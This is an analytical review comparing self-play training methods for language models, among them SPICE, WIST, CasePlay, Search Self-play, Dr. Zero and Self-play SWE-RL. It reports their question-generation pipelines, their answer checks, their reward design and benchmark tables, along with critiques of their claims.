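At step 50, the challenger wrote a question about the diameter of the Moon. By step 480, it wrote one about a fictional planet whose moon has the same diameter as ours, 3,475 km, orbits at 374,000 km and causes perfect eclipses. The planet's star is as wide as our Sun, and the solver has to find the approximate distance from the planet to the star. The options are 74.8 million, 149.6 million, 374 million and 1,391 million km, and the reference answer is 149.6 million.

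Two objects look the same size when their diameters are in the same proportion to their distances, so the distance d satisfies

$$\frac{3{,}475}{374{,}000} = \frac{1{,}391{,}000}{d}$$

$$d = \frac{1{,}391{,}000 \times 374{,}000}{3{,}475} \approx 149{,}707{,}626 \text{ km}$$

This is about 108,000 km (0.07%) more than the figure in the passage. The two would match if the moon orbited at about 373,731 km, which rounds to the 374,000 in the question.

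The difference does not matter in this multiple-choice question because the nearest wrong option is half the correct distance. The solver's published solution contains a small division error (it gets 149,708,489) but still selects the right option.

If the question were free-form with the same reference answer, a solver that calculated correctly would earn 0, because SPICE checks mathematical answers with a program that tests whether they are equal, and the calculated 149,707,626 does not equal the reference 149,600,000. A solver that skipped the calculation and recalled the Earth's distance from the Sun would earn 1. If all eight attempts were correct calculations, the pass rate would be zero and the question would look impossibly hard.

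Because the question is multiple choice and mentions our Sun and the geometry of eclipses on Earth, a solver that recognises 149.6 million km as the distance from the Earth to the Sun can choose it without any calculation.

The solver's answers to this question also changed during training. An early version guessed that stars are about 1,000 times as far away as moons and chose 374 million km. A later version set up the proportion, solved it and checked the result. Liu and colleagues present this as reasoning rather than memorisation. But it is a single chosen example, and the solver had to recall the Sun's diameter, which the question leaves out.

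### What the software checks

The software checks that the question and answer are in the required format and that the solver's final answer agrees with the extracted one. It does not check whether the question has only one answer, whether the extracted answer follows from the passage, or whether the passage is true. The challenger must supply supporting quotations and its own solution with each question, but the published algorithm never compares them with the passage or the answer.

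The challenger's reward indirectly discourages some wrong answer keys. If the extracted answer is wrong and the solver is reliably right, no attempt matches the key and the challenger earns almost nothing. But if the solver's attempts split evenly between the right answer and the wrong one in the key, the challenger earns the maximum. SPICE also requires an exact match for short phrases, so a correct synonym earns nothing.

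Liu and colleagues write that grounding "prevents hallucination", but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. They do not measure how many of the extracted answers are correct, whereas Huang and colleagues did measure the accuracy of R-Zero's votes.

The error rate matters because training on wrong answers lowers a model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined earlier findings that models can learn well from entirely wrong answers, and found that many of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Models trained on truly wrong answers scored 8 to 10% below models trained on clean ones, and improved training algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO. Human annotation errors in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

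The missing check also affects how to read SPICE's evidence that both roles improve. When Liu and colleagues gave the solver from step 200 questions from later challengers, its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they gave later solvers questions from the step-200 challenger, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. The second result is good evidence that the solver improves at this kind of question. The first fits harder questions, but vaguer questions or less accurate reference answers would also lower the pass rate.

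*Golden Goose* avoids extraction errors by using the text itself as the answer. It uses a form of fill-in-the-middle, removing a piece of a text and making that piece the correct option in a multiple-choice question. It produced more than 700,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science, but it has no challenger, so the tasks do not adapt to the solver.

### Results on four base models

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and two OctoThinker models and averaged the scores on seven mathematics and four general reasoning benchmarks. For comparison, they ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero themselves with the published code. They also replaced SPICE's challenger with a fixed 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote questions from the same documents, so that only the solver trained.

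| Model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B challenger | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE has the highest average on every model, by 1.9 to 3.5 points over the best alternative. The fixed challenger came second on the 4B model but last among the trained models on both 8B ones, so a larger question writer did not reliably make up for one that adapts. (SPICE also did worse with its own challenger left untrained.)

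On OctoThinker-8B, SPICE beats the best baseline on only four of the eleven benchmarks: AMC, GSM8K, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. On the other seven (Minerva, MATH-500, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro and BBEH), it ties the best baseline to the first decimal. That baseline is Absolute Zero on three benchmarks, R-Zero on three and the fixed challenger on one.

Other groups have since compared SPICE with R-Zero and found smaller differences in most cases. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) reimplemented SPICE and took R-Zero's scores from the paper by Yu and colleagues. *WIST* reran R-Zero and reimplemented SPICE from its description because Meta had not released the code. The table shows SPICE's lead over R-Zero in points.

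| Model | Liu and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | *WIST* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 4.9 | – | 2.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

SPICE is ahead of R-Zero in every comparison, which is reasonable evidence that it is better, but its lead on Qwen3-8B-Base in both later papers could be due to chance. Neither paper reimplemented SPICE exactly. The version in *WIST* trained for 50 steps instead of 640 and used only mathematical documents.

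Gains from different papers are hard to compare directly because the papers report different scores for the same model even before self-play training. Qwen3-4B-Base scores 68.2 on MATH-500 in the SPICE paper and 57.0 in *WIST*, an 11.2-point gap that is larger than any of these frameworks' leads over another.

### Which documents and which questions

Liu and colleagues tested each half of the corpus and each question format separately on Qwen3-4B-Base. In three rows of their results, the reported overall score is one to two points below the average of the eleven benchmark scores it should summarise, so the table includes both figures.

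| Training material | Mathematics | General | Overall (printed) | Overall (average of the eleven) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General documents only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Mathematical documents only | 53.4 | 29.8 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| Multiple choice only | 46.9 | 35.7 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Free-form only | 52.5 | 31.8 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| Both kinds of document and both formats | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

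Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing both kinds of document and both formats gives the best overall performance, but in the recalculated averages, mathematical documents alone and free-form questions alone do as well as the mix. Those averages give mathematics more weight, because seven of the eleven benchmarks are mathematical. If mathematics and general reasoning count equally, the mix comes out ahead. It is then a sensible compromise between two kinds of skill, but there is no sign that the materials strengthen each other.

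The choice of documents strongly affects which skills improve. Compared with general documents, mathematical ones led to scores 9 points higher in mathematics and 7 points lower in general reasoning. Question format shows the same pattern, which may partly reflect practice, since most of the general benchmarks are multiple choice.

Liu and colleagues also trained a variant without documents, which scored 40.7, against 43.9 with documents in the same comparison. The untrained model scores 35.8, so about 60% of the gain appeared without documents. They do not explain where this variant gets its reference answers, so it is hard to tell whether the documents helped by providing better answers or more varied questions.

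### Training directly on the text

A model can also learn from documents by predicting each next word. Fan and colleagues ran this control on the same corpus as their own framework, DARC, and their reimplementation of SPICE. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks. For next-word training, Fan and colleagues report separate mathematics and general averages, which the table combines.

| Model | Before | R-Zero | Next-word training | SPICE | DARC |
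|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 56.3 |

Next-word training alone raised the 4B model's score by 7.0 points, compared with 8.3 for SPICE, and the 8B model's by 2.3, compared with 4.0. It needs no challenger or reference answers and uses far less computing. Liu and colleagues ran no such control, so some of the gain they attribute to self-play over documents may be achievable with the documents alone.

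DARC does better than both by using the passage differently. A judge model first checks that each question is based on the passage, and the challenger receives −1 if it is not. A copy of the solver that can read the passage then answers the question eight times, and the majority answer becomes the reference answer. The solver in training sees only the question. SPICE does not check that the question is based on the passage, and it uses a single extracted answer as the reference.

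Voters who read the passage have only a small advantage. Fan and colleagues compared answers written with and without the passage, on questions where the two differed in accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Base did better with the passage only 50.9% of the time. On passages longer than 5,000 tokens the share fell to 39.2%, so the passage lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. Replacing the informed vote with an ordinary one lowered DARC's mathematics average by 1.7 points and its general average by 0.5. SPICE's challenger has an easier task, because it can choose a question whose answer it has already found. But some of its passages are also longer than 5,000 tokens, and a model can extract a wrong answer from a long text.

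DARC also trains the challenger first, against a fixed solver, and then trains the solver. Fan and colleagues argue that training both together gives the challenger outdated feedback. Suppose the solver gets a question right 45% of the time. The challenger's reward then favours slightly easier questions, but after the solver's next update the pass rate may be 55%, and the challenger should have made them harder. Their proof applies only to questions whose difficulty lies between the solver's ability before and after one update, so it shows that the problem can occur but not that it is large.

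### WIST: passages from the open web

Someone has to assemble a suitable corpus for SPICE, which is harder in specialised fields. WIST instead starts from the name of a subject and finds its own passages on the web. It organises the search as a tree of topics that grows during training. One branch in the mathematics tree runs from calculus to differential equations to the method of undetermined coefficients, which is specific enough to use as a search term.

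At each level, the program chooses a branch based on how useful that branch's recent questions were. It counts a question as useful if the solver's answers vary enough. With eight attempts, this means three, four or five are correct. The program keeps the last five results for each branch. It draws a random number for every branch from a probability distribution based on these results, and follows the branch with the highest number. It usually chooses a branch with four useful questions out of five over one with a single useful question, but untested branches also get a chance.

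One option at each level is a placeholder for an undiscovered topic. When the program selects it, the model proposes a new topic. At every level except the lowest, the program accepts the proposal only if it closely matches the title of a Wikipedia article, which guards against invented fields of study.

The program then searches the web for the topic at the end of the branch and filters the pages. It rejects unwanted sites, including ones that might contain benchmark questions, and pages whose titles are not close enough in meaning to the topic. It also removes menus, advertisements and duplicates. The rest of the loop is almost the same as SPICE's: one model plays both roles, and the challenger reward has the same shape.

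WIST also uses a rule-based filter to remove question-answer pairs that are malformed or that the software could not verify by comparing answers. This filter does not check whether an answer is true, and none of the web filters checks whether a page is accurate, so a well-formed question with a false answer from a mistaken web page passes every stage.

The table shows average scores on the same eleven benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used.

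| Model | Before | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 46.2 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

WIST is ahead of SPICE by 0.7 to 1.3 points on four of the five models and behind on the smallest, OctoThinker-3B. The differences are small, but they suggest that pages from an automatic web search can replace a carefully selected corpus without much loss. *WIST* attributes the OctoThinker-3B result partly to noisy web pages, on the assumption that they mislead a small model more. The paper's filtering experiment offers little support for this. With only basic page cleaning instead of the full filters, OctoThinker-3B lost 0.5 points, less than any of the other three models tested, while OctoThinker-8B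 lost the most, 1.7.

The gain comes from choosing branches by usefulness, which added 1.2 points over choosing them at random. When the program chose at random, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 41.9, about the same as SPICE.

WIST is easier to adapt to a new subject than SPICE, and its strongest results are in medicine. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of medical exam questions, using each method's best checkpoint. SPICE used a corpus of medical papers.

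| Model | Before | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST, random branches | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.9 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 40.2 | 45.1 | 53.1 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 49.1 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 55.4 | 59.1 |

The 8B model improved by more than 12 points with each of the two methods that use documents, and by less than 5 with R-Zero. Documents helped much more here than in mathematics, which makes sense because a model can work out a sum from first principles but has to know medical facts. The 4B model barely improved with any method.

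WIST raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 4.7 to 10.0 out of 100 on a physics benchmark that gives partial credit for formulas. *WIST* describes the method as best suited to fields with checkable answers, whereas questions in law and medicine often have several acceptable ones.

### CasePlay: medical case reports

Case reports are articles in which doctors describe one patient's illness from the first symptoms to the outcome. *CasePlay* (2026) trains on 4,281 of them from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. Its researchers first applied SPICE to these reports and found two problems. SPICE's challenger kept asking about the most obvious facts in a report. Many questions of ideal difficulty, meaning a 50% pass rate, were also poor, with 31.3% of them scoring 0.6 or less out of 1 on a rubric for question quality.

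CasePlay deals with the repetition before self-play starts. The challenger extracts up to four knowledge points (short clinical lessons that the text supports) from each report. It then writes each question around one of these points, taking them in turn. Without this step, 64.5% of its questions asked for a diagnosis.

One published report describes a 35-year-old woman with years of abdominal pain and diarrhoea. Her bowel looked normal on examination, but biopsies contained unusually many eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Three of the resulting questions show a range of quality:

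- Budesonide, a steroid, relieves the patient's symptoms, but they return when doctors lower the dose. What explains this? The answer is steroid dependence, and the solver has to distinguish it from options such as a drug that never worked.
- Biopsies show "marked intramucosal eosinophilic infiltration". What is the diagnosis? The answer is eosinophilic gastroenteritis and colitis, which the solver could pick by matching one word.
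- The patient relapses, cannot take prednisone (another steroid) and has severe back pain with morning stiffness. What is the most appropriate next treatment? The answer is adalimumab, the drug that worked for her.

The treatment question shows a limit of taking answers from documents. The report establishes that adalimumab helped this patient, but one case cannot establish that it is the best choice for others like her.

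CasePlay uses the solver to judge question quality. The solver scores each question from 1 to 5 on whether answering it requires several clues, whether it takes more than one step of reasoning, and whether the wrong options are plausible. CasePlay adds these scores to the challenger's difficulty reward, which has the same triangular shape as R-Zero's. The challenger and solver are separate models that take turns training.

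The judge should mark down a question like the one about the biopsies. It cannot catch a wrong reference answer, because its input does not include the report and none of its three criteria covers correctness. A low score reduces the challenger's reward but does not keep the question out of the solver's training pool, which excludes only questions with format errors. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.71 overall with those of DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, and 0.63 for the quality of the options.

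The table shows average accuracy on seven medical and scientific benchmarks. All the self-play methods started from the same models, which had first been trained on example questions and answers.

| Model | Before self-play | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC | CasePlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.1 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 42.1 |

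CasePlay leads on all three models. The 8B figures are averages of three training runs, and the methods rank in the same order on most of the seven benchmarks. But the confidence intervals of CasePlay and DARC overlap on all seven, and CasePlay is clearly ahead of SPICE on only two. R-Zero, which uses no documents, gained nothing on two of the three models.

Self-play also contributes much less here than the training before it. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote example questions and answers from a fifth of the reports, and training on them raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 41.0 to 63.1. CasePlay then added 3.1 points. The framework therefore needs no human-written questions, but most of its improvement depends on a strong outside model.

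The comparison with a fixed set of questions is a better argument for self-play. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about 19,000 questions from the same reports, and the prepared 8B model trained on them for as many steps as in CasePlay. It scored 64.1, which is 2.1 points lower than with CasePlay's challenger, a much smaller model than DeepSeek-V3.2 that adapted to the solver. Without updates to CasePlay's challenger, the score fell to 63.2, almost the same as before self-play.

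Removing the judge lowered the score from 66.2 to 64.3, and removing the knowledge points lowered it to 64.9. The judge's scores also made the difficulty more suitable, as the share of questions that the solver got right in some attempts but not all rose from 27% to 38%. Most questions were still too easy or too hard to give the solver any training signal under GRPO.

The largest gain, from 66.0 to 72.3, came on LiveClin, a benchmark of questions about individual patients. The researchers removed every report that LiveClin uses, along with near-copies of benchmark questions, from the training set, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the gain. But LiveClin's patient histories closely resemble the training material, and the gain on the more general biology and health questions of MMLU-Pro was only 0.6.

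## Search Self-play: questions built from a known answer

In SPICE, a model can extract the wrong answer from a passage. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) avoids the extraction step by giving the challenger the answer first. The challenger receives a name, a date or a short phrase, looks up related facts with a search engine, and writes a question that should lead back to that answer. The solver sees only the question and has to find the answer with the same search engine, which searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns three passages per query.

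The reference answer therefore exists before the question is written. Errors occur instead in the question, which may not lead to that answer or may also lead to others.

### One training step

A single model plays both roles. Each step of training runs as follows:

1. The program draws 256 answers from a stored list. It gives each one to the challenger, along with the number of searches the question should require.
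2. The challenger searches, works backwards from the answer through linked facts, and writes one question.
3. The program applies format rules. The question must stand between the required tags, must not be empty or very short, and must not contain the answer. The challenger must have searched at least once.
4. The program collects every passage that the challenger's searches returned and mixes in four unrelated passages from other searches in the batch. A model then answers the question from these passages alone, without searching. The question survives only if this answer matches the given one.
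5. The solver answers each surviving question five times, with the search engine but without the collected passages. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
6. The challenger earns 1 minus the pass rate. GRPO updates the solver. REINFORCE, an older method that needs only one question per answer, updates the challenger by making each output more probable in proportion to its reward.

A judge model decides whether two answers mean the same thing. The algorithm uses the solver itself in step 4, but the experiments used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by default, which is more than four times the size of most of the models being trained.

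### From Castle Drogo to a question

In one published example, the challenger receives the answer "Castle Drogo" and has to write a question that takes three searches. Its first search shows that the architect Edwin Lutyens designed the castle, which is in Devon. Further searches show that Lutyens and Gertrude Jekyll laid out the Edwardian garden at Hestercombe House. The challenger then asks for the 20th-century castle in Devon whose architect created that garden with Jekyll. The solver searches for Jekyll's partner at Hestercombe, finds Lutyens, then searches for his castle in Devon and answers correctly. It needed two searches instead of three, and a single search for "20th-century castle in Devon" might have found the answer.

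Suppose the challenger's question had been only "What did Lutyens design?" The challenger's passages mention the castle, the garden and an orangery at Hestercombe. The checking model could easily answer with the orangery, and the program would then discard the question.

The check would probably accept a slightly narrower question, such as what Lutyens designed in Devon, because Castle Drogo is the only such work in the challenger's passages. But the solver's searches also found the Devon County War Memorial in Exeter, which Lutyens designed. A solver that named the memorial would be right but score 0. The check shows that the question leads to the given answer within a handful of passages, and a second valid answer usually lies outside them.

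The unrelated passages only partly help. Lu and colleagues give the example of a challenger that has found five biographies and asks who was born first. The question has a clear answer among those five people but not in an open search, and an extra passage about someone born earlier would expose the problem. But an unrelated passage will rarely mention another Lutyens building in Devon.

One ambiguous question that passed the check was "Temptations singer", written for the answer Otis Williams. The challenger's passages were mostly about Williams, so the checking model gave his name. The Motown group had many singers, and the program marked one of the solver's published attempts wrong for answering David Ruffin.

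The challenger's reward encourages questions with more than one valid answer. Absolute Zero gives no reward for a question that every attempt fails, but here such a question earns the maximum reward of 1 once it has passed the check. If the solver keeps giving valid answers other than the expected one, the challenger learns to write more questions of that kind. The only safeguard is the check, which is a single attempt by a model that may have memorised the answer.

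### How much the check contributes

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different versions of the check. They tested the resulting models on three benchmarks of mostly single-fact questions (NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA) and four of multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle). The table adds the untrained model's averages and an overall average across the seven benchmarks.

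| Check | Single-fact | Multi-hop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| Challenger's passages only | 58.5 | 38.2 | 46.9 |
| With 1 unrelated passage | 58.5 | 36.9 | 46.2 |
| With 4 unrelated passages | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |
| With 7 unrelated passages | 57.8 | 35.9 | 45.3 |

Starting from a known answer helped little without a check that the question led to it. Training without the check added less than a point, compared with 8 points for the full method.

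The evidence for using four unrelated passages is weaker. The multi-hop score falls with one passage, rises with four and drops below the untrained model's score with seven. Lu and colleagues attribute the last drop to confusion during checking. But each row seems to come from a single run, and the uneven pattern suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

The check rejects almost all questions at the start of training and about half by the end, so the program fills the gaps in each batch with valid questions it stored earlier. It empties this store every ten steps. The base version of the 7B model scored 48.7 with this schedule and 44.4 when the store was never emptied.

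Training failed when Lu and colleagues gave invalid questions a reward of −0.1 instead of 0. The challenger's output became more random, and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. Nearly every question is invalid at the start, and their version of REINFORCE does not subtract an average reward. A negative reward therefore makes the question the challenger wrote less probable without favouring a better one. Absolute Zero gives −1 for an invalid program but avoids this problem by comparing each reward with the average.

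### Results and the supplied answers

Lu and colleagues tested on 500 questions from each of seven benchmarks (125 from Bamboogle), and a judge model marked the answers. The table shows the average over all seven.

| Starting model | Before | After Search Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 56.3 |
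| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 |
| ZeroSearch-7B | 43.6 | 45.9 |
| R-Search-7B | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |

The last three are search agents that other groups had already trained by reinforcement learning. The score rose on all seven benchmarks for all nine models, which would be very unlikely by chance. Several of the gains are only about two points, though, and the sampling error in each average is about one point.

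Training only one role improved scores much less than training both. With a fixed challenger, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 44.2. The solver soon answered about 90% of the questions correctly, and its benchmark scores then began to fall. With a fixed solver, the model reached 41.7, barely above its starting score.

The method starts from 50,000 answers that Lu and colleagues sampled from public training sets, although they describe it as needing no supervision. Those sets include NQ and HotpotQA, which are also two of the test benchmarks. The method discards the human questions but keeps a list of things people asked about. Some of that list probably helps on similar tests, but it cannot explain all of the improvement, since the base model gained most on TriviaQA (40.4 points).

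Search-R1 trained a 7B model on both the questions and the answers from NQ and HotpotQA, and the model scores 53.9. Search Self-play, which discards the questions, brought the two plain 7B models to 48.7 and 49.5. The training methods differ in other ways too, but human questions still seem to be better than the challenger's.

### Evolve on Graph: the answer as the result of a query

The known answers can come from a knowledge graph, as in *Evolve on Graph*. This makes it much less likely that a question has a second correct answer, because a program can look up every entity in the graph that fits a set of conditions.

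Before training, the program picks one of six patterns, such as a chain of two links or two conditions on the same entity. It walks through the graph at random to fill the pattern with real facts, turns the result into a formal query, and runs it to get all the answers. It discards queries with no answers or too many. The challenger then receives the pattern with only the starting points named, searches the graph for the missing entities, and writes the question in ordinary language.

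One published query starts from a recipe for country sourdough bread and asks for its techniques, which are kneading and slashing dough. A random walk alone would have ended at one of them, say kneading, and only that answer would have been counted as right. The solver's reward depends on F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found. A solver that listed both techniques would get an F1 of 2/3. If the question had ten right answers and only one was counted, a solver that listed all ten would score only 0.18. Challengers could then earn reward for questions with several answers, because the solver's correct attempts would look like failures.

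Running the query returns its correct answers, but the challenger's question may mean something else. *Evolve on Graph* therefore uses a check like the one in Search Self-play. The model answers the question using only the facts that the challenger retrieved, and the program keeps the question if the result exactly matches the query's answer set. The check can still fail, because the model could guess the answers and the evidence can be too narrow to reveal a badly worded question. The paper's conclusion that every accepted question has evidence that determines the complete answer set is therefore too strong.

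In the paper's example, the query is for a country where people speak both French and Jèrriais, and the answer is Jersey. The challenger looked up Jèrriais, found Jersey, retrieved the languages spoken there, and wrote a question naming both. If it had asked only where French is spoken, its evidence would still have mentioned no place but Jersey, and the question could have passed. The solver's search returned five French-speaking places, including Mali and Chad, and listing all five would have scored an F1 of 1/3.

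The answers are also complete only as far as the graph is. As published, that search result does not include France.

The challenger's reward is the same bell curve as SPICE's, but it uses the actual variance of the solver's F1 scores. If the solver gives five equally half-right answers, the challenger earns the minimum reward, whereas SCOPE's formula would give it the maximum. On the three benchmarks that use the Freebase graph, the solver answered an average of 62.0% of questions correctly with this reward, compared with 60.4% with the triangle reward and 58.5% with 1 − p.

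With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method averaged 61.6% on five public benchmarks, up from 35.7% for the same model with the same tools before training. The best rival method that used no annotated questions reached 54.1%. On a graph about car design, with 500 test questions written by experts and no training questions, the method beat the best rival by 17.8 points.

Training on human-annotated questions gave mixed results compared with self-play. The researchers trained the same model separately on the questions from each of three Freebase benchmarks and measured its average F1 across all three. Self-play scored 58.1. The set of 27,623 questions gave 62.7, the set of 3,058 gave 58.4, and the set of 36,954 gave 56.3.

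Replacing the query results with random-walk answers lowered the share of correct answers by 14.7 points on the benchmark with the most complex questions and by 5.3 points on each of the others. Random walks also rarely produced questions with several conditions, so the drop cannot be attributed to incomplete answer sets alone. No experiment removed the check on wording.

### SPARK: a graph built from scientific papers

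Most scientific papers do not come with a knowledge graph. *SPARK* (Park, Kim and Choi, 2026) builds one automatically and uses it to train Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small model that reads both text and images.

Each node in the graph is part of a paper, such as a paragraph, figure, table, equation or claim. Simple rules link each part to its neighbours and to the sentences that cite it. A vision-language model then compares parts with similar content and labels the relation between them, such as a result supporting or contradicting a claim. Links between similar concepts join different papers into one graph.

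The program samples a path of one or more links, the challenger writes a question about it, and the answer comes from the content of the last node. The solver receives neither the path nor the graph. Difficulty depends on the path's length, which grows during training, and on which types of link the model has recently got wrong. The challenger's task does not depend on the pass rate for each question.

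The solver's reward adds three scores. The first compares its answer with the reference answer, the second measures whether the path follows links in the graph, and the third compares the answer's numbers and concepts with the nodes on the path. As defined, the second score gives the solver no feedback on its answer, because it depends only on the path, which the program drew from the graph. Yet the measured overlap between the model's reasoning and the intended path rose from 0.41 to 0.57 when this score was added. Either the code computes something different from the formula or something else caused the change.

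Park and colleagues compare their model with SPIN, an earlier self-play method, which they ran without the graph's rewards. The last three rows of the table come from their own test of 450 questions on 50 papers.

| Test | Before | SPIN | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 90.1 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| DocVQA | 95.3 | 95.6 | 96.8 |
| ChartQA | 84.6 | 83.1 | 89.0 |
| One link | 59.3 | 57.3 | 63.7 |
| Two links | 54.7 | 54.7 | 61.2 |
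| Three links | 51.8 | 53.3 | 60.3 |

The paper concludes that the graph helps more on questions with more links. The trained model's lead over the untrained model grows from 4.3 points to 8.5, but its lead over SPIN barely changes (6.4, 6.5 and 7.0). With 150 questions per row, either pattern could be chance. A large model also generated the test questions from paths in the same kind of graph, so the test favours a model trained on such questions. In a separate comparison of the three rewards, the full method scores 44.8 on two-link questions instead of 61.2, and the paper does not explain the difference.

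SPARK does not test whether the question leads to the last node's content. Its links also depend on a model's judgement, unlike the facts that *Evolve on Graph* queries. Taking the answer from a graph is therefore a much weaker guarantee of correctness in SPARK.

*Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) addresses ambiguous questions by changing what the challenger is given. The challenger receives the chain of facts that leads to the correct answer and at least one misleading branch, and its prompt requires a question that only the correct answer fits. The challenger also has to confirm by web search that a solver could find the facts.

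### Dr. Zero: no separate check

The search agent in *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) starts from a document instead of an answer. Its challenger receives a Wikipedia passage and a number of links, from one to four. The challenger picks a fact in the passage, searches for each further link, and writes both the question and the answer.

No program or model then tests the answer. The prompt requires the passage or the search results to support every link, and the solver's pass rate is the only other safeguard against errors. With five attempts, the challenger earns 1 if exactly one is correct, 0.75 for two, 0.5 for three, 0.25 for four, and 0 for none or all five. It can also earn up to 0.5 for correct format. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong and ambiguous answers remain.

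One published question asks which other Melbourne player appeared in both the 1988 and 2000 Australian football grand finals. The challenger's searches found no name, so it chose Robert Harvey from what it called historical knowledge. Harvey spent his career at another club, St Kilda. If none of the solver's attempts names him, the question earns no difficulty reward and the solver learns nothing from it. But if one attempt in five makes the same mistake, the challenger earns the maximum reward and training reinforces the wrong answer.

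Dr. Zero still came close to Search-R1 on the seven benchmarks used to test Search Self-play. The scores in this test are much lower than those from Lu and colleagues' judge model because a program compared answers word for word.

| Model | R-Zero with search | Search-R1 | Dr. Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 38.4 | 37.2 |

The 3B model beat Search-R1 on all three single-fact benchmarks and lost on all four multi-hop ones. When Yue and colleagues adapted R-Zero to use the search engine, 95.6% of the questions it wrote had only one link. Dr. Zero's schedule assigns two to four links to 60% of its questions.

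The 3B model improved through three rounds. The 7B model rose from 36.6 to 37.2, then fell to 36.0, and the table gives its second-round score. Yue and colleagues attribute the instability partly to a technical fault in how the program handles text across several searches, so the drop is not clear evidence that wrong answers had accumulated.

In a one-round test, a reward that peaks at a 50% pass rate lowered the score slightly, from 30.4 to 29.5. Removing the starting passage lowered it much more, to 24.5.

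Estimating difficulty took most of the computing, because every attempt involves several searches. GRPO would need several questions from each passage and several attempts at each question, or 20 runs per passage. Yue and colleagues instead write one question per passage and compare its reward with those of other questions that have the same number of links, which takes six runs. This cut the challenger's training from 85 to 33 GPU hours per round, with about the same final score (32.6 against 32.0).

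*SearchMaster* (2026) also starts from documents, but the challenger must record a chain of evidence, and a separate, fixed model judges the solver's answers. *SearchMaster* estimates difficulty from the number of different searches in the solver's successful attempts, so a question is not rated harder merely because the solver found a different valid answer.

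## Self-play SWE-RL: software bugs checked by tests

Search Self-play gives the challenger the answer before it writes the question. Self-play SWE-RL also starts from an answer, in this case working software. The challenger breaks the software, the solver repairs it, and the project's own tests check whether the repair succeeded. Wei, Sun and colleagues, most of them at Meta, describe the framework in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model with 32 billion parameters takes both roles, working in each as an agent that runs commands and edits files over many steps.

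### From a working project to a bug

Each task starts from a Docker image, a packaged copy of a computer system that contains a project's source code and everything the code needs to run. The challenger gets no list of tests, no command for running them and no information about the programming language. Its instructions take it through these steps:

1. Explore the project and choose existing tests that pass, cover several code files and finish within 90 seconds.
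2. Write a script that runs these tests, and a parser that turns the output into a list of passes and failures.
3. Introduce a bug, either by deleting code from several files or by undoing past changes found in the project's version history. Then fix trivial breakages, such as failed imports, so that the project still runs.
4. Run the tests again and confirm that some of them fail.
5. Delete or weaken some of the tests that catch the bug.

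The challenger submits the script, the parser, a list of the test files and two patches (records of changes to files). One patch adds the bug and the other weakens the tests.

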